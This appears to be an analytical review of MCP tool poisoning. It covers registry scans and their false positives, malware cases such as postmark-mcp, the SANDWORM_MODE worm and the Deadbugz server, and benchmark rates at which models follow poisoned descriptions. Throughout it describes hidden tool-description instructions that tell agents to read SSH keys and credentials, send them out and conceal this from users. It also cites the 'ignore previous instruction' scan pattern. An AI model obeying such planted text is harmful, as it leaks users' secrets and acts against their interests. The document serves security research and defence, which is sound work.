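The user who gives approval may never see the tool's description. The official MCP registry stores a summary of each server, its packages and its network addresses, but no tool definitions. Li and Gao found that some hosts show only the server's name, status and a switch to turn it on. Others list every tool with its description and parameters.

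### Plain language and disguised code

A poisoned description can be easier to recognise than malicious code, if someone reads it. The description of Invariant's addition tool contained instructions in ordinary English for the model to read a private key and not mention it. A reader needs no programming knowledge to see that something is wrong. The model also has to understand the description, which limits how far an attacker can disguise it, whereas scrambled code still runs even if no reviewer can follow it.

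The attacker can instead make the instruction sound reasonable. In Microsoft's invoice example, the pretext was fraud detection. Honest developers write similar instructions. Li and Gao found an email server whose tool for listing messages had a passage labelled "Important", which told the model to use a second tool to remove a message from the inbox. This resembles Invariant's attack in form, but the user of an email assistant may well want the message removed. A reviewer has to know what the server is for to distinguish such an instruction from an attack.

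Undisguised code can pose the same problem, since a line that adds a blind-copy recipient to an email is suspicious in one program and a normal feature in another.

### Four servers out of 73

The best-known estimate of how common tool poisoning is, 5.5% of servers, comes from *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025). The test behind that figure was much smaller than later papers suggest. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, for instance, reports the result as 5.5% of 1,899 servers, an easy misreading of the original abstract.

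Hasan and colleagues collected 1,899 repositories in March 2025, partly from a list that Anthropic maintained and partly by searching GitHub for code that used the MCP libraries. They dropped every repository with fewer than ten stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, which left 583. A general code analyser could examine all of these automatically. But to use mcp-scan, the researchers had to install each server with its dependencies and access keys, so they drew a random sample of 83. The scanner worked on 60 of them, and on another 13 after its maintainers fixed a fault, so the 5.5% is 4 servers out of 73.

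In their results, Hasan and colleagues call these cases "potential" tool poisoning, and they don't report checking the four descriptions by hand. Even as an estimate of how many servers mcp-scan would flag, 4 in 73 is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 13%. The code analyser found exposed credentials in 3.6% of the 583 servers, which is well inside that interval, so the comparison doesn't establish their conclusion that poisoning is more common than exposed credentials.

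The timing makes it less likely that deliberate attacks caused the four flags. Hasan and colleagues completed their list of servers on 20 March 2025, twelve days before Invariant published its notification. All the listed servers therefore existed before the attack was named, although their developers could have changed the descriptions before the scan.

The scan didn't examine the servers' code or configuration, so it also missed two risks that the researchers noticed during installation. One server needed access to the entire disk, and another approved sensitive operations automatically.

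### Why a match isn't an attack

Li and Gao searched far more servers with a simpler method. They used MCPInspect to look for variations on "ignore previous instruction" and for labels meant to get the model's attention. It extracted tools from about 31,000 listings in four registries, though some listings pointed to the same server, and flagged 18 servers. When Li and Gao read the flagged descriptions, they found that most belonged to demonstrations, such as a deliberately vulnerable server for teaching security. Five belonged to servers whose developers had told the model to use other tools, apparently without realising that the host might run the wrong one. Li and Gao don't identify any of the 18 as a real attack.

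A matching phrase shows only that a description contains certain words. Confirming tool poisoning requires showing that those words instruct the model to act against the user's interest. Confirming an attack on real people also requires evidence that the server's supplier intended this and that users connected the server. None of the registry scans tried to confirm an attack on real people.

False alarms are common even at the first step. In April 2026, AppSec Santa, a security website, ran Cisco's mcp-scanner and Invariant's mcp-scan on 33 local servers with 433 tools. Of the 27 hits from the pattern rules, 6 were genuine concerns and 21 (about 78%) were false positives, in which the rules had flagged standard tool descriptions as threats. This was a small test by one person, but it is a reason for caution about the four unchecked flags in Hasan and colleagues' sample.

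False alarms matter more when real attacks are rare. Suppose one server in 10,000 is poisoned, and a scanner always flags poisoned servers but also flags 1% of honest ones. A scan of 10,000 servers would then produce about 101 flags, and about 100 of them would be false alarms.

### A census with no hits

A later search found no poisoned descriptions. For *Same Name, Different Server*, Obada Kraishan downloaded the records of all 21,643 servers in the official MCP registry in August 2026 and obtained source code for 14,353 of them. His scanner examined tool definitions, program code and package manifests (the files that list a program's dependencies) separately. No server matched any of its four patterns for tool poisoning, which covered text that overrides earlier instructions, tells the model to hide something from the user, demands that it read credential files, or uses the emphatic labels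 found in published attacks.

Kraishan found no such text in 14,353 servers and calculates that at most 0.027% contain it. This limit is probably too low, because the scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories and couldn't detect poisoned definitions in the rest. The same formula gives a limit of about 0.09% for a sample of 4,238. Both limits assume that the scanner's patterns catch every poisoned description, but Kraishan acknowledges that they would miss disguised instructions.

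Zero hits are also compatible with Li and Gao's result. At their rate of 18 in 31,000, one would expect only two or three flags in 4,238 repositories, most of them teaching examples.

Kraishan checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand, 42 from each of the seven weakness classes that had produced any, and judged 56% of them correct. Accuracy varied widely between classes. The scanner was right in 39 of 42 findings of unpinned dependencies, but in only 7 of 42 findings of command injection (a flaw that lets an attacker's input run as a command). Kraishan therefore cut his estimate for command injection from 1.06% of servers to 0.18%. He had no poisoning hits to check, so the accuracy of the scanner's four poisoning patterns remains unknown.

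The census suggests that crude poisoning of the published kind is rare or absent in the open-source part of the official registry, though it doesn't rule out subtler poisoning or poisoning elsewhere. Careless configuration is much more common there. After correction for false positives, nearly 7% of the scanned servers had unprotected network access, such as accepting connections from any address or running with authentication switched off.

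### Servers that change after review

Kraishan also compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one. About half had changed their registry description, packages or network addresses. Of the 8,900, 41% had made at least one silent change, in which the wording or destination changed but the identifiers stayed the same. Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days, so a careful review could be out of date on the day someone finished it.

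In the most worrying changes, 370 servers kept their names but moved their remote addresses to different hosts. Kraishan thinks most of these were routine migrations. But the registry can't distinguish a migration from a takeover, and the protocol doesn't notify users who have already connected to the server. A new host can supply new code and new metadata, so a redirection can invalidate an earlier review of either.

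None of these figures measures rug pulls in tool metadata. Kraishan tracked the registry's description, which is a summary for people, and a developer can leave it unchanged while rewriting the text for the model. If a registry recorded the tool definitions for each version, outsiders could see such a change in a local server. For remote servers, users can already do something similar with mcp-scan's fingerprints. They can't fingerprint the operator's code, so a remote server's text is easier to monitor than its code.

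Scans of live servers also go stale. *Exposed by Design* (2026), an audit of servers open to the internet, reports that 41.6% of confirmed servers were gone by the next run, about 72 hours later. It also reports that 91.8% of the audited servers had no OAuth login, the standard way to control access to an online account. But in Sohail's study, most of the reachable remote servers required a login. The two studies chose their servers differently, and an auditor that tests live servers may mostly reach those that don't require a login.

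### postmark-mcp

The first malicious tool server to attract wide attention worked without poisoned text. Postmark sends email for companies, and in September 2025 someone published a package called postmark-mcp on npm. The security company Koi discovered that version 1.0.16 secretly copied every email sent through it to an address at giftshop.club.

Techzine's *Malware in MCP server reveals fundamental security problem* describes the package as a popular server that a backdoor had infected for months, but Postmark states that it had nothing to do with the package and had not published its MCP server on npm before the incident. According to Koi, Postmark had a genuine server with the same name on GitHub, and the attacker copied its code, added one line and published the result on npm.

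The claim about months is also doubtful. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), the attacker uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version two days later. Koi reports 1,500 downloads a week and guesses that about 300 organisations were sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day through the package. The Hacker News (2025) reports 1,643 downloads in total across all versions. Koi sells protection against such packages, and its estimate depends on assumptions about how many downloads led to active use.

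Neither Postmark nor Koi describes any instruction to the model. According to Koi's timeline, version 1.0.16 added the blind copy and changed nothing else. The agent called a mail tool, as the user wanted, and the tool's code added the extra recipient.

Poisoning the description would have gained this attacker almost nothing. Users sent their outgoing mail through the server, so its code could copy every message without the model's help. If a poisoned description had made the model add the recipient instead, the address would have appeared in the arguments of the call that the host showed the user, where an attentive user could have noticed it.

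The case also weakens the claim that malicious code wouldn't get through. The attacker put the malicious code in plain, readable form on line 231, and npm distributed it. Koi's detection system flagged the new version because the package's behaviour had changed. This check on the code worked, but only after people had installed the package. The developer then deleted the package from npm, but copies remained on users' machines.

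Another npm package, mcp-server-postgres, took the name of an official database server. OSV's *Malicious code in mcp-server-postgres (npm)* (2026) lists it as malicious because an installation script sent the machine's name, the current folder and a few other details to an outside address. The script ran before any host could request a tool list. The address included the words "canary-log", so the package may have been a researcher's experiment rather than a theft.

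### A worm that installed its own tool server

In February 2026, the security company Socket reported a worm (a program that spreads by itself) called SANDWORM_MODE that used poisoned metadata. Infosecurity Magazine's *Shai-Hulud-Like Worm Targets Developers via npm and AI Tools* reports that Socket found it in at least 19 npm packages from two publishers. SecurityWeek reports that some of the packages had names resembling those of popular programs, including Claude Code. When a developer ran one of these packages, its code stole credentials from the developer's machine and automated build systems, and used stolen accounts to infect more projects.

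The worm also wrote a tool server to a hidden folder and added it to the configuration files of several hosts. According to SC Media, the server offered three tools with ordinary names, such as "lint_check", whose descriptions contained hidden instructions for the AI. CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* reports that the instructions were to read SSH keys and cloud credentials and send them out without telling the user. It lists Claude Desktop, Cursor, VS Code and Windsurf as targets, and a separate analysis by Endor Labs also lists Claude Code and Continue.

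This was tool poisoning in real malware, but it closely fits the critics' argument because the worm's code was already running on the developer's machine and stealing credentials. There seems to be no public data on how many credentials the attackers obtained through AI assistants, or whether they obtained any that the code had missed.

The planted server could outlast the infected package because it had its own folder and its own entry in each host's configuration. But that advantage came from the code, since a planted server with clean descriptions would also have started with the host. The poisoned descriptions may have helped the attackers avoid attention, because security software might flag an unknown program that opens a private key but not a coding assistant that reads files all day. The assistant could also have used connected accounts that the malware had no login for, although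 the reported instructions were to collect credentials stored on the machine.

The worm's tool server reached its victims without their approval and without a listing in an MCP registry. A registry scan like Kraishan's could therefore find no poisoned descriptions even while attackers were using them elsewhere. A scan of the npm packages could catch the worm by its code. A user who ran mcp-scan on an infected machine might have caught the descriptions, but only after the code had run.

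### What attackers seem to prefer

The confirmed cases suggest that attackers prefer malicious code to poisoned metadata. postmark-mcp and mcp-server-postgres used only malicious code, and SANDWORM_MODE added poisoned descriptions on machines that its code already controlled. Microsoft says it has seen poisoned descriptions used against companies' agents, but it names no victim. No publicly documented theft seems to have involved a server with clean code and poisoned metadata.

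Three cases are very few, and security companies are better equipped to find malicious code than poisoned descriptions. They routinely scan new npm packages, and copies of a package can survive after its publisher deletes it. The operator of a remote server can withdraw a poisoned description and leave no copy. A theft through an agent also looks like ordinary tool use, and many MCP systems keep poor logs. If analysts caught half of all malicious packages but only one in fifty poisoned descriptions, equal numbers of attacks would produce 25 known malicious packages for every known poisoned description.

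Other factors make tool poisoning more likely to be found and reported. Researchers and security companies have been looking for it since April 2025, and whoever found the first clear theft by that route would get a lot of publicity. Crude examples in public registries would also be easy to find. The lack of confirmed cases there is fairly good evidence that attackers rarely publish crude examples, but it is little evidence about remote servers that require a login, private servers inside companies, or instructions worded like normal documentation.

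Weak checks would also give attackers a reason to prefer malicious code. npm published postmark-mcp, and nine of the eleven registries that OX Security tried accepted its malicious test server. When almost everything gets through, *p* and *q* are both close to 1, and the attacker does best with code because it doesn't depend on a model following instructions. If registries blocked malicious code before anyone could install it, *p* would fall, and attackers would have more reason to try clean code with a poisoned description.

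## How often do models act on poisoned metadata?

The critics argue that malicious code is at least as reliable a means of attack as manipulating the agent, because code in a local server runs whenever the host starts the server. A poisoned description works only if the model follows it and neither the host nor the user stops the resulting call.

How much less reliable the text is depends on *m*, the probability that the text causes the harm. This equals the probability that the model proposes the harmful call, multiplied by the probability that no check then stops it. Most experiments measure only the first probability. Published rates vary greatly between models and depend heavily on the attack's wording and the test's design.

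### Code and text in the same tool

Only one published experiment seems to have tried both routes in the same setting. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026) used a Markdown formatting tool and seven hosts, including Gemini CLI, Codex CLI and Claude Code, all running GLM-5.3-Flash. The user had already accepted a harmless version of the tool, and an update then made it malicious. In one version of the attack, the new code did the harm when the agent called the tool. In the other, the new description included an instruction for the model to make an extra call to another tool. Each attack aimed to steal a file of fake credentials, place an order through a test service, or replace a research note with specific text.

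Averaged over the 21 combinations of host and goal, attacks through the tool's code succeeded in practically 100% of tasks, and attacks through its metadata succeeded in 20.2%. The metadata attacks succeeded most often at stealing credentials (29.4%) and least often at replacing the note (14.4%). The 14.4% understates the damage, because the agent overwrote the note with the wrong text in another 196 of 700 tasks.

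This is the situation the critics describe, since the researchers had put every target within the code's reach. With *c* close to 1, a poisoned description could have added almost nothing. The test even made the attack slightly harder for the code, which had to wait for the agent to call the tool instead of acting at launch. When Kan and colleagues repeated the attack with a tool for CSV statistics, the agent garbled 33 calls, which stopped both the attack and the user's task.

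The same model followed the added instruction at very different rates depending on the host. The agent made the extra call in 297 of 300 tasks in Claude Code and never in OpenCode. Kan and colleagues suggest that each host's prompts may influence whether the model treats the instruction as part of the normal procedure.

Poisoned text succeeded more often than malicious code in only one part of the experiment. There, an automated reviewer that combined Cisco's scanner with a language model checked the malicious versions before installation. It blocked the code in all 105 rounds but let the poisoned description through in 10. The text then succeeded in about 3% of tasks and the code in none, the pattern that defenders of the concept predict. But when the researchers scrambled the code in a separate test, the same reviewer no longer blocked it, and the attack succeeded in 96.7% of tasks.

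### Results on 2025 models

The first large benchmark for tool poisoning was *MCPTox*, from August 2025. Its researchers took 45 real servers with 353 tools. In each test, they added a poisoned tool to a real server's list and gave the agent an ordinary request. They counted a success only if the agent chose one of the legitimate tools for the malicious action, for example by reading an SSH key with the server's own file tool. Every test therefore gave the agent something to misuse. The researchers scored the calls the agent proposed, not their effects, and they didn't test malicious code for comparison. (The size of the benchmark is unclear. The paper gives 1,348 cases, its breakdown by type of attack adds up to 1,497, and a later paper cites 1,312.)

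The average attack success rate over 20 model settings was 36.5%. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, 72.8%. Qwen3-14b had the lowest, 5.1%, with its reasoning mode off, so that it answered without first working through intermediate steps. Attacks that tried to change a detail of a tool call the user wanted, such as an email's recipient, succeeded 46.7% of the time, compared with 26.7% for attacks that tried to make the agent call an unrelated tool during an ordinary task.

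More capable models were often easier to attack. Qwen3-8b followed the poisoned text in 14.0% of cases with reasoning off and 41.8% with reasoning on. The researchers argue that the attack exploits a model's skill at following instructions.

Attacks rarely failed because a model recognised them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at under 3%. Most attacks that failed did so because the model ignored the poisoned text. In another 18.9% of failures, the agent called the poisoned tool itself. *MCPTox* counts this as a failed attack because it isn't stealthy, but the call could still send data to the attacker if they operate that tool's server.

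These descriptions followed a few fixed patterns, but an attacker can try many wordings. *MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested automatically optimised descriptions in 12 model settings, using the 548 *MCPTox* cases in which the attack aims to make an ordinary request trigger an unrelated tool call. The highest attack success rate was 84.2%, for GPT-3.5-turbo, compared with 48.2% for the original descriptions. Optimisation raised the rate from 59.5% to 82.9% for o1-mini but made almost no difference for DeepSeek-R1 (66.0% and 66.7%). Qwen3-8b with reasoning off remained hard to attack, at 7.4%. In the setting most favourable to the attacker, a detector flagged only 0.3% of the optimised tools.

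The result for GPT-3.5-turbo needs some caution because Li and colleagues give a starting rate of 48.2%, while *MCPTox* reports rates between 1.2% and 6.8% for the same model and type of attack. The two papers agree much better on most other models, and the reason for this discrepancy isn't clear. The result for o1-mini is therefore a safer example of the effect of optimisation. It suggests that tests with fixed wording can seriously underestimate *m* against a persistent attacker.

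### Eighteen models in July 2026

In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli tested 18 models with 45 attack scenarios for *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026). They connected each model to its tools through 11 agent frameworks (code libraries that do much of a host's work) and through OpenAI's interface alone. The agent had a folder containing a fake secret, the attacker's server, and a trusted server with five tools for handling files and making web requests. Unlike *MCPTox*, this experiment ran the tools and recorded what reached the attacker's address.

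The attack succeeded in 2,113 of 9,215 valid runs, or 22.9%. That figure covers both poisoned descriptions and other routes, such as instructions in tool results. In the 26 scenarios that relied on a poisoned description, the success rate was 27.2%.

The attacker's address received the fake secret in 255 runs, or 2.8% of the total. This probably underestimates how often a real theft would succeed. In another 1,067 runs, the agent passed the attacker's address to a tool on the malicious server, but the researchers had built those tools to record the call without sending anything. A real attacker's tool could have completed the theft.

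The choice of model mattered enormously:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models acted on poisoned metadata far less often than its older ones, so more capable models aren't necessarily more vulnerable. But newer models aren't always safer, since Mistral Large 3 acted on poisoned metadata twice as often as Mistral Large 2.

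Explicit refusals were also more common than in 2025. Claude Opus 4.8 resisted the attack in 522 runs, and in 223 of those it refused and cited the poisoned description. But in 4 of the 10 runs in which Claude Sonnet 5 fell for the attack, it identified the text as a prompt injection and still made the harmful call.

Shaikh and Montaruli based their scenarios on published attacks, and they acknowledge that some models' training data may have included similar ones. The 0.4% result for Claude Fable 5 therefore doesn't show how the model would respond to new wording optimised against it.

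Attack success rates for the same model can vary widely between tests. *MCPTox* reports a rate of 70.9% for DeepSeek-R1, one of the highest in that benchmark, while Shaikh and Montaruli report 3.6%. The two teams used different attacks, tools and definitions of success, and possibly different versions of the model. A rate from either study is a poor guide to what would happen in another deployment.

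### Refusal by the model, blocking by the host

A model can prevent harm by refusing a poisoned instruction, and a host can prevent it by blocking the call, but only the host's protection remains when a user switches models. In the July tests, almost all the protection came from the models. Shaikh and Montaruli examined the frameworks' code and found that none checked tool descriptions. Nine of the 12 setups had rates between 23.4% and 26.1%.

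The other three differed for reasons unrelated to any deliberate defence. Pydantic AI's rate was 16.6% because it doesn't accept two tools with the same name, which happened to stop 14 of the 45 scenarios. AG2's rate was 4.6% because it rarely completed the calls the models proposed. The rate for smolagents was higher, at 34.4%, which Shaikh and Montaruli attribute to the way it presents tools to the model as code.

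Llama 4 Maverick's rate varied by 36.5 percentage points across the nine similar setups, a difference the averages hide. This variation and the contrast between Claude Code and OpenCode suggest that a host can strongly affect whether a model complies, even if the host checks nothing.

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports about these weaknesses to four organisations, which rejected all of them. Microsoft said of its AutoGen framework that "the attacker must already control the MCP server", and that AutoGen's documentation describes servers as trusted. This argument is essentially Chen's rule about the airtight hatchway, and is weaker for remote servers. LangChain's developers replied that their library should pass on a server's information unchanged and wasn't the right place for checks.

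A host could block some attacks with a simple scanner. Shaikh and Montaruli wrote one that searches descriptions for suspicious wording, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Most of the false alarms were descriptions that legitimately mentioned another tool.

The seven-host comparison from November 2025 tried to measure the protection that complete hosts provide. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* gives one verdict for each host and type of attack, not a success rate:

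| Host | Reading secret files | Logging tool use | Phishing link | Running a remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Stopped | Partial | Stopped | Stopped |
| Cursor | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Cline | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Succeeded |
| Continue | Stopped | Stopped | Partial | Stopped |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Claude Code | Partial | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
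| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Stopped | Partial |

The attack succeeded fully in 5 of the 28 combinations and partly in 7. The test included a file server with access to the user's home folder, so the agents again had a legitimate tool to misuse. The researchers conclude that the host matters more than the model, but their test can't separate the two effects because the hosts didn't all use the same models. Cursor used several models under its default setting, Gemini CLI used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Langflow used Claude Opus 4. The other hosts mainly used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

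The paper often explains its results by the model's behavior. It attributes the failure of the file theft in Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue to refusals by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Five of the seven hosts didn't check tool descriptions, and the other two checked them only partly. The phishing attack failed in Gemini CLI and Claude Code only because they run in a text terminal, where it couldn't create a clickable link. The remote script is a doubtful test of poisoning, because Cursor and Cline ran it "when explicitly instructed", which may mean the tester asked for it.

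None of these experiments shows how often an ordinary user would stop a harmful call. Kan and colleagues, for example, approved every call a host asked about. An attentive user would lower *m*, but someone who approves everything would leave it close to the measured rate.

### The newest models

For the newest frontier models, the published results cover only prompt injection in general. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, released by Anthropic in July 2026, and 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, in a test by the security company Gray Swan. No attacks succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic's safety evaluations of Opus 5 include robustness to prompt injection, but there seems to be no separate result for tool metadata.

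OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 have the same limitation. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that instructions hidden in content the agent processed succeeded 3.77% of the time against the Sol version of the model, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Such content includes emails, web pages, files, code repositories and tool responses. VentureBeat's comparison of earlier models lists four settings in which Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 (tool use, coding, computer use and browsing) and one in which OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 (connectors to other services). VentureBeat found no published injection test from Google for Gemini 3.

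General prompt injection tests can show how much protection comes from outside the model. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial digest of Anthropic's results, reports that browser attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 80.41% of the time without additional safeguards and 7.43% of the time with them. Against the later Claude Mythos Preview, one of 148 attacks succeeded without additional safeguards.

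A model's resistance to instructions in web pages or tool results may not predict its resistance to poisoned metadata. *MCPTox* took another benchmark's attacks, which were written for tool results, and put them in tool descriptions. Against Qwen3-8b with reasoning on, they succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for attacks written for descriptions. *MCPTox* suggests that the moved attacks failed because they didn't specify when the model should act. A low attack success rate on a general test could therefore mean only that the attacks didn't suit the channel.

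The July experiment is therefore the best direct evidence on recent frontier models. It found rates below 2% for Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, and 12.4% for GPT-5.5. No one seems to have published a tool-poisoning rate for Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6.

### Twenty sessions at 5%

A poisoned description usually enters the model's context in every session that connects to the server, so an attack with a low success rate per session can still be likely to succeed at least once over many sessions. If the attack succeeds with probability *s* in each session, and sessions are independent, the probability of at least one success in *n* sessions is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*. At 5% per session, the probability over 20 sessions is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

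The table applies the formula to that rate and to three rates from the July experiment. The results are only a rough guide because they depend on a user's session being as dangerous as an average test run.

| Chance in one session | Chance over 20 sessions | Chance over 100 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (Claude Fable 5) | 8% | 33% |
| 1.5% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 26% | 78% |
| 5% | 64% | 99% |
| 22.9% (all models) | 99% | Nearly 100% |

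Repeated sessions add the most risk when the code can't reach the target. When *c* is zero, going from one session to 20, each with a 5% chance of success, raises the added risk from 5 percentage points to 64. If the code would succeed 95% of the time anyway, the same 20 sessions raise it from about 0.25 points to 3.2.

The assumption of independence is doubtful because the same model keeps reading the same text. Shaikh and Montaruli ran their whole experiment twice and got the same verdict in 93.5% of cases. If every case had a 22.9% chance of success each time, the two runs would have agreed only about 65% of the time. The attack evidently succeeds almost every time with some combinations of model, host and text, and almost never with others.

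Kan and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They ran each combination of host and goal in five rounds of 20 tasks. For 5 of the 21 combinations, the average and spread they report are possible only if the poisoned text succeeded in all 20 tasks of one round and in none of the 80 tasks in the other four.

Success rates in tests also rise less with repeated attempts than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that general prompt injection succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with 10 and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% with 10 and 99% with 100. For Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, VentureBeat reports success rates of 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200, though at least one of 200 independent attempts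 would almost certainly have succeeded.

In the extreme case, a 5% success rate could mean that the attack always works on one user in twenty and never on the others. A randomly chosen user would then have a 5% chance of being a victim after one session and the same chance after twenty.

The risk can also change between sessions. It increases if the operator of a remote server rewrites a description that isn't working, or if the user later connects a mail server, which gives the attacker more tools to exploit. But the user may notice a strange call and remove the malicious server, or a model update may stop the attack from working.

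Whether sessions are independent matters less to an attacker whose server has many users, because the expected number of successes is the success rate multiplied by the number of sessions either way. If 10,000 people each use a poisoned server once and the success rate is 0.4%, the attacker can expect about 40 successes.

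## In which threat models is poisoning the decisive vector?

Poisoning is the decisive vector if an attack fails when the poisoned metadata is removed and the attacker keeps everything else. Success rates don't test this, because they measure only how often a poisoned description works, and an attacker who could do the same harm without the description gains little from it.

Whether poisoning is decisive depends on the harm and on what else the attacker can do. A malicious local server can steal an SSH key with its own code, but it may need the agent's help to use an account whose token a cloud provider holds. An attacker who can't poison a tool's metadata may still be able to put instructions in the tool's results, as long as the agent has a reason to call it.

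Some attacks have two decisive vectors. For example, stealing a contract takes both a poisoned description and malicious code if a sandbox blocks the server's file access but not its network access. In other attacks, neither vector is decisive because either would succeed alone.

The Coalition for Secure AI writes that a deployment's security depends on where the server's code comes from, where it runs and what it can access. People often misjudge where the code runs. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali et al., 2025) warns that confusing local programs with remote servers leads to dangerous misconceptions about privileges. The cases below differ in these three conditions and in what the attacker wants.

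| Threat model | Harm | What happens without the poisoned metadata? | Is the metadata decisive? | Most useful defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious local server, no sandbox | Theft of an SSH key | The code reads the key | No | Vet the code or sandbox it |
| The same server, without access to the user's files | Theft of a contract the agent can read | The code can't open the contract | Yes, unless tool results can replace it | Limit the agent's authority |
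| Malicious remote operator | Theft of files the user never shared | The code can't reach the files | Yes, unless tool results can replace it | Limit the agent's authority and pin the metadata |
| Honest server, later taken over | Theft of data | The code still gets whatever the server handles | Only for other data | Pin the code and the metadata |
| Attacker who can edit only the text | Any | The attacker has nothing left | Yes | Review the text and limit the agent's authority |
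| Seller who wants its tool chosen | The user gets a worse or dearer tool | The tool competes on an honest description | Yes | Show agents verified facts instead of sales text |
| Agent with no other tools or private data | A false answer | The code returns a false answer | Rarely | Check important answers |

### Attackers who control the server

When a malicious local server runs without a sandbox, the test supports the critics. Scanning or pinning the metadata gives almost no protection, because the attacker can leave the description clean and steal the key with code. Once a sandbox blocks access to the files, vetting the code matters less and what the agent is authorized to do matters more.

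In an August 2026 campaign, a remote attacker relied on text. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026), a disclosure by Pillar Security, describes a server called productivity-suite that offered to format and summarise text. The server counted each client's tool calls and, after the third, began sending tool descriptions and prompt templates with instructions to look for SSH keys, cloud credentials and other secrets, and to hide this from the user. A scanner that connected once and read the tool list would have found nothing wrong.

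One GitHub account tried to spread the server by opening 23 pull requests (proposed changes to other people's projects) in about 75 minutes. Seventeen added the remote server's address to a project's MCP configuration, four configured Python to run a script at a hidden path on the developer's machine, and two proposed directory listings. When Pillar reviewed them, maintainers had closed 19 and merged none.

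In the 17 remote cases, the operator's code would have received only the text that agents sent for formatting or summarising. To get anything else, the operator needed to give the model an instruction, but could have put it in a tool result, since the agent was already calling the tools. In the four local cases, the script would have run with the developer's privileges if the file was on the machine, so it could have stolen the same secrets directly.

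Deadbugz is evidence that someone outside a laboratory has tried to use poisoned metadata where code wouldn't have worked. Fogel reports no stolen credentials, so the case doesn't show a successful theft. The motive is also uncertain, because the account published the server's source code and linked to a public profile on X, which a thief would probably avoid doing.

A host that fingerprinted tool definitions, as Fogel recommends, would detect Deadbugz when the text changed. Fingerprints wouldn't help if the first description was malicious and the user approved it without reading it.

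When an attacker takes over an honest server, whether they need poisoning depends on whether the server already handles the data they want. Postmark-mcp's publisher controlled it from the start, but its users were in much the same position as those of a hijacked server. The Hacker News reported fifteen clean releases before the one that copied their emails. Malicious code was enough to do this because the emails already passed through the server. In Microsoft's example, the attacker needed the agent to fetch the unpaid invoices because the server didn't already handle them.

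Users therefore need to pin both code and metadata if they can. With a remote server they can pin only the metadata, so they also need to control what the agent sends. Microsoft (2026) recommends a filter that inspects the parameters of each call and blocks sensitive data. This filter works the same way whether the instruction to send the data came from a description, a tool result or an email.

### Attackers who can edit only the text

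Some attackers can't change a server's code but can change its tool descriptions. If a developer generates those descriptions automatically from another company's API documentation, anyone who can edit the documentation can put instructions in the tool metadata. A contributor to an open-source server might do the same with a pull request that changes only a description, if the reviewer treats it as routine documentation.

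The critics' objection assumes that whoever writes the text also writes the code. It doesn't apply to these attackers, who write only the text. Removing the poisoned text would therefore stop their attack.

The best-documented examples are close relatives of tool poisoning, in which a legitimate service passes on an outsider's text as documentation. Context Hub, for example, is a registry of more than 1,000 API documents for coding agents. LAP's *“Stack Overflow for AI Agents” Sounds Great* describes a test in which a poisoned document recommended a nonexistent software package. The researcher ran 240 trials in isolated containers, with two APIs, three models and four effort settings. Haiku, Anthropic's small model, added the fake package to the project in every run and never warned the developer.

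An attacker could then publish malware under the fake package's name, and the developer's computer might install and run it. The text would then lead to the malicious code, whereas the critics assume the code comes first. Vetting the registry's own code wouldn't reveal the problem.

The attacker would first have to get the document accepted. According to SC Media, it seemed to Mickey Shmueli, who ran the test, that Context Hub's reviewers put the volume of documentation ahead of security and merged such contributions quickly. This is the judgment of one researcher who wanted to demonstrate a weakness, but it fits the general tendency to review text less carefully than code.

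Exploiting a flaw in Context7, a server that supplies software documentation, required even less, because the attacker didn't need anyone to accept a contribution. Library maintainers could add "Custom Rules" for AI assistants, and Context7 passed them on without filtering. SC Media's *Context7 MCP Server flaw could allow malicious instructions for AI assistants* describes how an attacker could register a fake library, add malicious rules, and wait for a developer's assistant to look the library up. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks*, the server had more than 8 million npm downloads.

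VulnCheck's *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions* says the rules could make an agent send out credentials or delete files on the developer's machine. Infosecurity Magazine calls the flaw critical, but VulnCheck rates it medium, at 6.4 out of 10. In that score, VulnCheck rates the harm to Context7 itself as none and the harm to connected systems as high, as one would expect when all the damage comes from an agent acting as a confused deputy.

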